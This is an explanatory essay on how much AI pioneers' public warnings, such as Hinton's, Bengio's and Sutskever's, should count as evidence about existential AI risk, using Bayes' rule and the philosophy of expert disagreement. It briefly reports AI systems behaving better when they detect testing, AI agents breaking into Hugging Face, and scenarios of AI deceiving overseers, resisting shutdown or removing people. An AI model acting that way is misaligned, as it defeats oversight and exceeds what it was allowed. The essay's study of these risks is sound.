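# How to weigh AI researchers' public turns toward safety as evidence about AI risk

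## Who changed their minds in public, and what did they do?

Since 2023, several of the scientists who made modern AI possible have warned publicly that it could end in catastrophe, and a growing number of employees at AI companies have joined them. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in May 2023. Suppose someone outside the field hears only that he is a Nobel laureate who left Google to warn the world about AI. Should that change their view of the danger, and by how much?

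The sentence is slightly wrong. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, the year after he left (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, HuffPost Greece). The error is small, but most people meet these warnings in a similarly compressed form. The warnings' value as evidence depends a good deal on the details left out, such as what the person had worked on before and what they gave up to make the move.

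### The terms

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI systems. A programmer sets up a network with many layers of simple arithmetic units and gives each connection between them a number called a weight. In training, the network produces an output for an example, the program measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over enormous amounts of data. Engineers don't write the rules the network ends up following. They can look at the weights, but they mostly cannot tell from them what the system will do in a new situation.

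Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio, a deep learning researcher in Montreal, compares AI systems to drivers who are rewarded for arriving sooner, so they learn where the speed detectors are and slow down only there. He thinks current training has the same flaw, since AI systems already behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said, "I believe no lab has solved alignment," according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

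An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers see several ways this could happen. People might use AI to design biological weapons, or an autonomous system might deceive its overseers and resist being shut down. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) describes the "nightmare scenario" as AI that improves AI faster than anyone can understand or contain. The usual end point of that process is superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at practically everything.

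p(doom) is the informal name for the probability that a person puts on AI causing such an outcome. People use it loosely. Among the figures that Axios collected, Hinton's is a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction and has no date attached. An average of those three numbers would not be an estimate of anything.

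It helps to ask how far the testimony supports one specific claim, that a well-informed, unbiased assessor would put the existential risk from AI at 10% or more. We can call this the risk claim. The threshold is a convention, but even Altman, who is among the optimists, told his interviewer that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, Mint reported. Someone who puts the risk at 2% rejects the risk claim but may still want a great deal of work on safety.

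### Hinton

Hinton is a professor at the University of Toronto who kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had given up on them. He helped popularise backpropagation with a 1986 paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that transformed computer vision. They formed a company around the technology, and Google bought it at auction for about US$44 million, according to Startup Daily's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023). Hinton then worked part-time on Google's AI for a decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun.

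On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton disputed the story's implication that he had left to criticise the company. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly"; Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post. He did not present himself as a whistleblower with inside knowledge. He was also 75 and working part-time, so he gave up less by leaving than a mid-career researcher would have. That doesn't make his warning less sincere, but it limits what his departure alone can prove.

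Hinton had some regrets about his own part. He told the *Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that another researcher would have done the work if he hadn't. He wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better. Since then he has campaigned almost full-time, and winning the Nobel Prize has brought him a larger audience. He has also broadened his claims. By October 2025, when he appeared on a podcast titled *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, he believed that AI might already be conscious.

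On 16 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton spoke to members of Congress at the Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders had convened the meeting and also invited the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Cotra had investigated an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). In the same month he described how a catastrophe could happen without any malicious person behind it. An AI system with a goal to achieve "may derive subgoals that cause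 it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) quotes him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

The Capitol meeting was a closed briefing, so the public has mainly Hinton's remarks to reporters to go by, including a warning he gave on his way out, as Fourlis reports. A month later, Hinton called President Trump a "corrupt, senile felon" in an interview (Common Dreams, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, 2026). Listeners who discount partisans now have a reason to discount him. But he was already warning about AI in 2023, three years before the insult, so politics can hardly explain where his warning came from.

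### Bengio

Before 2023, Bengio was as deeply involved in AI research as Hinton. In 2023, TIME credited him with laying the foundations of today's language models twenty years earlier, when he showed that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word. With Ian Goodfellow, he trained two networks against each other, one generating content and the other judging it. He also helped develop attention, a technique that lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. He did this work as a professor at the University of Montreal and turned down the salaries and computing power of industry. He told CBS News that he had spent his time making AI more intelligent and applying it to problems such as medicine and the climate. He did not list safety among these efforts, and he now says that for years he played down the concerns of colleagues who raised it.

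Bengio spoke out in March 2023, some weeks before Hinton, by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. DW reported that they wrote of risks to society and humanity as companies such as Google and Microsoft raced to build such programs. No major laboratory paused. Hinton did not sign that letter, but in May he and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July Bengio testified before a Senate subcommittee.

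After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and made Bengio its chair. The report surveys the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and they recorded a wide spread of opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI. Bengio's appointment shows that governments considered him a credible scientist, but it doesn't mean that the contributors share his estimate of the danger.

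The larger change was in Bengio's research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that tries to build AI that is honest by design and can act as a check on other systems. It started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany added C$300 million (US$216 million), AFP reported in *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. After the Hugging Face breach, Bengio began to expect trouble sooner, and LawZero moved to goals it could reach earlier. He briefed the UN Security Council that autumn.

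In October 2026 Bengio addressed the staff of the leading AI companies, many of whom had trained under him or on his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he concedes that insiders have access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but he asks those who truly put safety first to leave, and says that LawZero and similar groups need them. His position is odd because he had no such job to resign and is recruiting. Still, he has given up the research programme that made his name, which is a large sacrifice for a scientist.

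### Sutskever

The motives of Ilya Sutskever, who built AlexNet with Hinton as a student, are harder to judge. He helped found OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, co-led by Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. That November he took part in the board's dismissal of Altman, but within days he said he regretted it, and Altman returned. Fortune (2024) called the episode a failed mutiny. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* attributes the quarrel to ideology, with Sutskever wanting slower and safer development and Altman wanting a profit-oriented company. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) mentions only a "breakdown in communications". If SiliconANGLE's account is closer to the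 truth, the move against Altman is weak evidence about AI risk.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team. In June he and two colleagues started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which intends to sell nothing until it has built safe superintelligence. The founders said publicly that safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", as ABC News quoted in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. SSI's website also says it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", whereas Hinton and Bengio want the rapid advance of capabilities to stop.

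By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion, and PitchBook, a financial data firm, valued it at $32 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, had just agreed to invest billions more. SiliconANGLE noted that SSI had yet to release a notable model or research paper, and Globes reported that investors were pressing Sutskever for signs of a product. Someone might well found such a company because they believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, or because they believed it was near and lucrative. Without published work, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes to safety. Sutskever's record is therefore decent evidence that he expects superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that he would accept the risk claim.

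### Who is speaking, and what they did

People who give public warnings about AI differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain. The pioneers are the researchers whose earlier work made deep learning succeed, above all Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. They understand the method deeply and have long-standing reputations to protect, but those in academia may not have seen what companies are testing now. The founders are the people who started or lead the companies building the most capable models, such as Altman and Amodei. They can see everything their own company does, and their fortunes depend on it. The insiders are the other current and former employees of those companies. *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that three former employees, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind,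 spoke at a hearing on 5 October 2026 where senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath.

Some people fit more than one description. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, but people listen to him because of the work he did before and alongside that job, so he counts as a pioneer. Sutskever is both a pioneer, for his work on AlexNet, and a founder, for co-founding OpenAI.

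LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his mind and still thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. He belongs in any count of the pioneers, so a person who has heard only of Hinton and Bengio is missing the view of the third prizewinner.

People who "turned to safety" also did different things. The easiest act is to speak publicly, in an interview or by signing a letter. Changing one's research takes years and means giving up work one is good at. Giving up a post can mean losing salary, shares and influence. Hinton spoke and resigned, but he did not start an alignment laboratory. Bengio spoke and changed his research. Sutskever changed his research and left his post, but has said rather little in public about the danger. Founders have mostly spoken and stayed in their posts. Not everyone with such worries moves away from the companies. Paul Christiano,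 who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, the same week he wrote that superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean a permanent loss of control.

### September 2026

That week, p(doom) also reached a mass audience. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and it drew more than 110 million views on X. Hubinger, still employed at Anthropic, backed him in public, put his own estimate at more than 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios pointed out that none of this was new to researchers, and that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the laboratories heard the figure as they would hear an aircraft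 maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster before takeoff.

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress from both parties were already promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", AFP reported. The argument continued into December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the Democrats' plans for the Congress they were about to control.

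Much of the dispute was about the speakers. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people thought Hubinger had blundered by forgetting who was listening. Others suspected that his statement was a calculated attempt to make the company's product sound powerful.

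## When is a change of mind evidence?

Hubinger's critics doubted his judgement or his motives. Even if he and all the other speakers are honest and careful, an outsider still has to decide how much a warning should change their view, which requires knowing exactly what the warning is evidence for.

### Stating the claim

Events can hardly settle the claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If humanity is thriving in 2100, a person who gave 10% can point out that they thought survival nine times as likely as extinction. There is also no probability, independent of the evidence, that Hinton measured correctly and LeCun didn't. But people can be right or wrong about how much danger the available evidence supports, so we take the risk claim to mean that a well-informed, unbiased assessor would put the chance at 10% or more. Such an assessor either would or wouldn't, and we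 can ask whether Hinton was more likely to speak out in one case than in the other.

The assessor knows what the laboratories know and owns no shares in them. They also have to guess how governments and companies will respond, since the size of the danger depends on it. People who exchange p(doom) figures often skip that step. A footnote in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book on superintelligence, explains that one person may give a high figure because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe. Another may give one because they think people could prevent it but won't. Those two would want very different policies, yet both support the risk claim.

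A researcher's estimate of risk also depends on the outcome being estimated. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. The 46% is closer to an estimate of existential risk, since it includes futures in which most people survive.

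Some estimates are too vague to compare with any threshold. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance that badly made AI would cause extinction. He said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Axios suggested that people at AI labs sometimes use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, some speakers may pick it mainly because they can't rule out a catastrophe. A "10%" given without reasoning meets the threshold of the risk claim, but it supports the claim less than a figure the speaker has worked out and can defend.

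### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the testimony = odds before the testimony × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the testimony is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a listener gives the risk claim a probability of 30% before hearing about Hinton. They think a scientist in his position would have had a 40% chance of turning to public warnings if the claim were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the listener's odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody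 has measured how often eminent scientists start giving public warnings in either case. A listener who put the two chances at 25% and 20% would move only from 30% to about 35%.

The 46% is the probability that the risk claim holds, not the listener's p(doom). To calculate p(doom), suppose the listener thinks the ideal assessor would say 20% if the risk claim is true and 2% if it is false. Before hearing about Hinton, the listener's p(doom) is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. Afterwards it is about 10.3%. With these made-up numbers, a warning that doubles the odds on the risk claim raises p(doom) by about three percentage points.

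The same listener should become less worried when a comparable scientist examines the risk claim and stays calm. If a scientist has a 40% chance of turning when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the chances of not turning are 60% and 80%. Staying calm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which would lower the listener's estimate from 30% to about 24%. The possible rise is larger than the possible fall only because a turn is less likely than no turn. A listener who grows more worried when Hinton speaks out, but no less worried when LeCun doesn't, is miscalculating.

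### Converts and lifelong critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, was warning about superintelligence long before ChatGPT. If he gives another interview saying that AI may kill everyone, nobody should change their mind because of it, since he would almost certainly say so whether or not the claim was true. If the chance of his saying it is 98% when the claim is true and 95% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.03.

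Hinton's warning was much less predictable. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were weaker than the human brain before he came to see AI as a fairly imminent existential threat. An observer in 2020 might have put his chance of changing his mind within a few years at 10% if the risk claim was true and 4% if it was false. Both chances are small, but the strength of the evidence depends only on their ratio, which is 2.5. A change of mind also has a date, so a listener can look for what happened just before it.

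Surprise alone does not make a change of mind evidence, though. If a scientist had a 4% chance of turning whether or not AI is dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1. Anything that could change a scientist's views regardless of the danger moves the ratio towards 1, such as having more time to worry after retirement, the influence of worried friends, or enjoyment of the attention. Newspapers add a selection bias when they report on scientists who become alarmed and ignore those who read the same papers and remain unconcerned. Financial interest also moves the ratio towards 1, and it matters more for founders than for a retired professor.

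A long-held view can also be as good evidence as a conversion. Yudkowsky had to form his opinion at some point, and a listener who has never heard of him has not yet counted it. It may even count in his favour that he formed it before the worry was respectable, when fewer people were around to talk him into it. But a listener shouldn't count the same opinion again every time he repeats it.

A researcher's earlier opinion is also evidence. If Hinton's expertise makes his present view worth hearing, it should have made his earlier lack of alarm worth hearing too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses how people should treat their own past opinions. Leaving aside their recent rethinking, they should ask whether they would expect their earlier or later self to be right. New information favours the later self, and so does the discovery of a clear mistake. By 2023, Hinton had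 seen language models that he had not seen in 2013, which is a good reason to prefer his later opinion on how capable AI can become. It is less obvious that seeing these models made him better at judging whether people would keep control of them.

### When the reasons replace the speaker

Once Hinton explains why he is worried, the listener can weigh his reasons and may no longer need to rely on his reputation. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When the sprinkler is on, there is a 90% chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9%. But someone who already knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the path from being told that it is night. The night affects the path only through the sprinkler, so knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens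 off" the night.

Expert opinion works in a similar way, at least in theory. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist. A listener who has the arguments in full has no need of that inference:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

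In Yudkowsky's example, a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising statement about rocks. If they only assert it, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the listener should trust the geologist at most slightly more.

For that to work, the listener must be able to follow the technical case, which Yudkowsky says is otherwise "just impressive noises". He grants that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. A less informed speaker may have missed some, and the listener cannot tell this from the evidence the speaker did consider. He also notes that the strength of a step in an argument may rest on an intuition that the listener could share only after the same thirty years of experience as the expert. The first commenter under the essay added that the arguments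 people state are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter warned in 2024 that popular cranks win debates in front of audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical detail.

Only part of Hinton's argument can be assessed without relying on his authority. He argues that language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet know about a thousand times as much as a person, and that they can easily share what they learn. An engineer can check how copies of a model share knowledge, so on that point Hinton's name adds nothing for a competent listener. But the argument needs more steps to reach catastrophe, and some of them rest on judgement. When Harry Lambert of the *New Statesman* asked him for the best argument against his position, Hinton replied that LeCun thought it was rubbish, and that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it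 is saying. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes the exchange. LeCun holds that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton objected that this would rule out astrophysicists' understanding of black holes, which they can't act on.

The joke is a fair counterexample, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT understands anything. Hinton's confidence that it does may draw on what he has learned from fifty years of watching networks learn, most of which he couldn't write down. His opinion can therefore still inform a machine-learning researcher who has read all his arguments, while a senator who can't judge those arguments has to rely on it for nearly everything. The weakest point in the case for deferring to him is the assumption that a feel for how networks learn extends to how dangerous they will be.

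### Not silly, or correct?

People who already worry about AI have asked how much Hinton's support matters. Shortly after his Nobel Prize was announced in October 2024, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, started a thread called *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The user's own views had changed very little in response to either Hinton or LeCun, and the user guessed that people cite Hinton because his name persuades the public and elites. That would explain why activists care about him more than researchers do. Screening off predicts the same pattern, since most of the researchers on the forum knew the arguments before Hinton took them up.

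One commenter thought Hinton's concern was better evidence that the worry "isn't silly" than that it is correct, because he was very intelligent, had deep technical knowledge, seemed otherwise sane, and had no obvious personal stake apart perhaps from some Google shares. His concern makes it harder to dismiss everyone who is worried as a gullible nerd or a salesman promoting an investment.

By Bayes' rule, a single convert like Hinton can be strong evidence that worry about AI is reasonable but only weak evidence that the risk is high. Call the worry silly if no competent and disinterested person would hold it after a serious look. Suppose the chance of seeing such a convert is 1% if the worry is silly and 25% if it is reasonable. The likelihood ratio is then 25, enough to raise a listener's confidence that the worry is reasonable from 30% to over 90%. But a field with thousands of researchers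 would probably contain a few brilliant and badly frightened people even if a fair assessor put the danger at 2%, so the same event might have a likelihood ratio of 2 or less for the claim that the risk is high.

The two claims are connected for some listeners. A person may have given the risk claim a 3% probability only because they believed that no serious scientist accepted it. Once they learn that Hinton does, they no longer have that reason and are right to revise the figure. But they can't then count Hinton's view again as new evidence for the revised figure.

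One reply suggested that Hinton might have seen something inside Google, but he has not claimed to be revealing company secrets, so a listener who assumed this would be adding evidence he never offered. Another commenter guessed that Hinton was somewhat less confused than LeCun, but said he hadn't explained his thinking in much depth. This commenter took his argument to be that making something much smarter than us, without knowing how to control it, might go badly. Most people can weigh that argument for themselves, so if it is his whole case, his fame adds little to it.

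### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave two probabilities for the same threat in 2024. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his personal estimate as "more than 50 percent". He explained that he doesn't usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20% seemed plausible once he considered the opinions of everybody he knew. The lower range became the famous one. In December, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

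He must have deferred heavily to his colleagues to move from 50% to 15%. Averaging his estimate with one colleague's would have brought it down only to 25%, even if the colleague's estimate was zero. To reach 15% by simple averaging, he would have needed about four colleagues whose estimates averaged about 6%. Philosophers disagree about whether that much deference is reasonable for someone with his record.

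Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, and that being rational includes allowing for this. In one of his examples, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Neither is justified in assuming that the other made the mistake. Christensen concludes that disagreement among competent people often requires us to be much less confident than we would otherwise be.

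Elga defends a stricter rule, the equal weight view. He calls someone your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. When you do disagree, you should still think you are equally likely to be mistaken. To argue for this, he imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one friend could be 70% sure of being right each time they disagreed, that friend would end up extremely confident of being the better judge, with no evidence except that they kept disagreeing, which Elga calls absurd.

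Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving both sides' opinions equal weight leaves out the original evidence. Suppose one person reasons well and gives a hypothesis 20%, while another misreads the same evidence and gives it 80%. Equal weight would move both to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks people should weigh the opinions together with the evidence behind them. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague rejects it, but the proof still counts as evidence.

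This dispute makes little difference to an outsider who can't judge the technical evidence. Kelly accepts that people who have only their peers' opinions to go on should give each opinion equal weight, and an outsider choosing among equally qualified experts is in much the same position. They can't just adopt Hinton's 50% and ignore LeCun. A listener who can follow the arguments may move away from the average, as far as the arguments justify. The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that because not every philosopher believes it, those who do ought to become less sure of it. That is a good reason not to treat an average of expert opinions as exact.

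Hinton could have defended keeping his higher figure despite LeCun's disagreement. Elga observes that people who disagree about one hard question usually disagree about many related ones, so they often don't regard each other as peers. Two friends at opposite ends of politics won't move toward each other's views on abortion, because each thinks the other has been wrong about nearly everything connected with it. Hinton could likewise have declined to treat LeCun as a peer, because he thinks LeCun is mistaken about whether language models understand. An outsider with no opinion on that question doesn't have this defense and has to go by training, prizes and track record, on which the two men look much alike.

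Which of Hinton's figures a listener should use depends on whose other opinions the listener is counting. Elga advises someone who trusts an adviser's judgement, but has information the adviser lacks, to believe what the adviser would believe with that information. Suppose a listener trusts Hinton and also knows that many of his colleagues are less worried. Hinton knows that too, and his estimate taking it into account is 10 to 20%, so a listener who consults no other expert should use that figure. But a listener who is combining estimates from many researchers should put Hinton down at more than 50%, the figure based on his own reading of the evidence, because his colleagues' views are already counted through their own estimates.

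Mixing up the two uses counts some opinions twice. If three experts' private estimates are 50%, 9% and 1%, their average is 20%. If the first expert has already worked out this average and reports 20% in public, while the other two report their private estimates, a listener who averages the public figures gets 10%. The estimate has halved although nobody learned anything. The listener has counted the two less worried experts twice, once within the first expert's public figure and once under their own names. Each of them therefore has a weight of four ninths, and the first expert's private estimate has a weight of one ninth instead of a third.

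If all three experts adjust before they speak, they all report 20%, and the listener sees perfect agreement even though their private views range from 1% to 50%. Kelly similarly argues that a student who believes something because the teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a speaker has adjusted, because few are as open about it as Hinton was. Bengio, for instance, said in 2023 that he had arrived at around 20%. If that was his own reading of the evidence, it should go in the table next to Hinton's 50%, and its match with Hinton's public figure is a coincidence.

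## Are builders of AI experts on its dangers?

An outsider who can't evaluate the technical arguments has to decide how far to trust the people making them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can do this sensibly when two apparent experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. All five are harder to apply to Hinton and LeCun than to two engineers who disagree about a bridge.

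### Goldman's five sources

Goldman expects arguments to help a layperson less than one might hope, because many rest on what he calls esoteric premises, which only someone trained in the field can judge true or false. Anyone can understand Hinton's claim that an AI system with a goal might derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, but a senator can't judge from that how likely it is. The senator can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the senator can't check the answers. That test would need a long debate between well-matched opponents. Hinton's quip about astrophysicists and black holes was quick and funny, but Goldman warns that speed and polish may come from practice at debating.

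Counting the experts on each side works only if they made up their minds at least partly on their own. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence beyond his own opinion, even though each is as reliable as he is. Many AI researchers trained under the same few people, though they don't simply adopt their teachers' beliefs as the guru's followers do.

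Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement too, since those who award them vouch that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The Turing Award judges could vouch for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on how to make neural networks learn, but nobody can give a comparable award for judging the risk of human extinction. The prize also can't help anyone choose between the three men, because they all hold it.

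To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Financial interests can bias reassuring claims about AI as easily as alarming ones. In *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Cal Newport contrasted the alarmed researchers with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, objected that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a scare about AI.

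Goldman thinks a track record may be the layperson's best evidence. In 2000, hardly anyone could check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so the forecaster can build a track record only from smaller predictions about earlier events.

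Goldman also distinguishes between strong and weak experts. A strong expert knows many truths about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. A weak expert need only know the existing evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. Hinton is a strong expert on how neural networks learn. Nobody can yet show that they are a strong expert on existential risk, but Bengio is at least a weak one, having chaired an international review of the evidence, and Hinton has probably become a weak one after three years of campaigning.

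### Whose training bears on which question

Estimating existential risk requires answering at least four questions, and no ordinary career prepares a person for all of them.

| Question | Whose training helps | When a mistake becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become, and when? | Deep learning researchers, especially those training the newest models; economists and engineers who study chips, power and investment | Within months or a few years |
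| Can people control them? | Alignment researchers; computer security specialists | Often quickly for today's models; unknown for far more capable ones |
| How will companies and governments respond? | Political scientists, economists, lawyers and historians of regulation; people inside the companies | After years, and no two cases are alike |
| Would the harm be irreversible? | Epidemiologists, weapons specialists, experts on infrastructure and disaster recovery | Only after the event, if anyone is left to see it |

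Hinton and Bengio have much more relevant training for judging whether AI will far surpass people than for judging whether companies and governments would correct a loss of control or whether the harm would be permanent. How much their views should change a listener's estimate of the risk depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, a 40% chance that its makers then fail to control it, a 50% chance that companies and governments don't correct the failure in time, and a 60% chance that the resulting harm is permanent. Multiplying the four gives just under 10%. If Hinton convinces this listener that such AI is certain to arrive, the total rises only to 12%. A listener who started with a 20% chance of its arrival and the same other estimates would go from 2.4% to 12%. Hinton's authority on what networks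 can do should therefore affect people who thought AI was mostly hype much more than people who already expected superintelligence.

This calculation leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what its user wants, such as when a terrorist uses it to design a virus. A biologist's knowledge is more relevant to those disasters, and an alignment researcher's is less relevant.

### Intuition needs feedback

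Hinton's authority matters most when he relies on a feel for how neural networks learn that he can't put into arguments. Psychologists have studied when such intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they agreed on nearly everything that mattered.

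Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein conclude that for intuition to become reliable, the environment must be regular enough to provide dependable cues, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with rapid, clear feedback.

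Hinton's work on neural networks met both conditions reasonably well, because a researcher can change how a network trains, run it, and soon see whether it learns better. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition, because no such catastrophe has happened. Nobody has been able to learn which signs come before one, or to practise predicting such events and find out which predictions were wrong.

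Even the more ordinary political parts of the forecast are unlikely to be accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts on politics and economics made long-term political forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers did. They blame the task more than the experts, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. To illustrate this, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The outcome of AI development may likewise depend on who happens to be running a company or a government when a system goes wrong.

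Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, which they think is normal among professionals. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Such professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, and they may feel just as sure beyond it. Hinton's confidence about the future of human control is therefore weak evidence that he is right.

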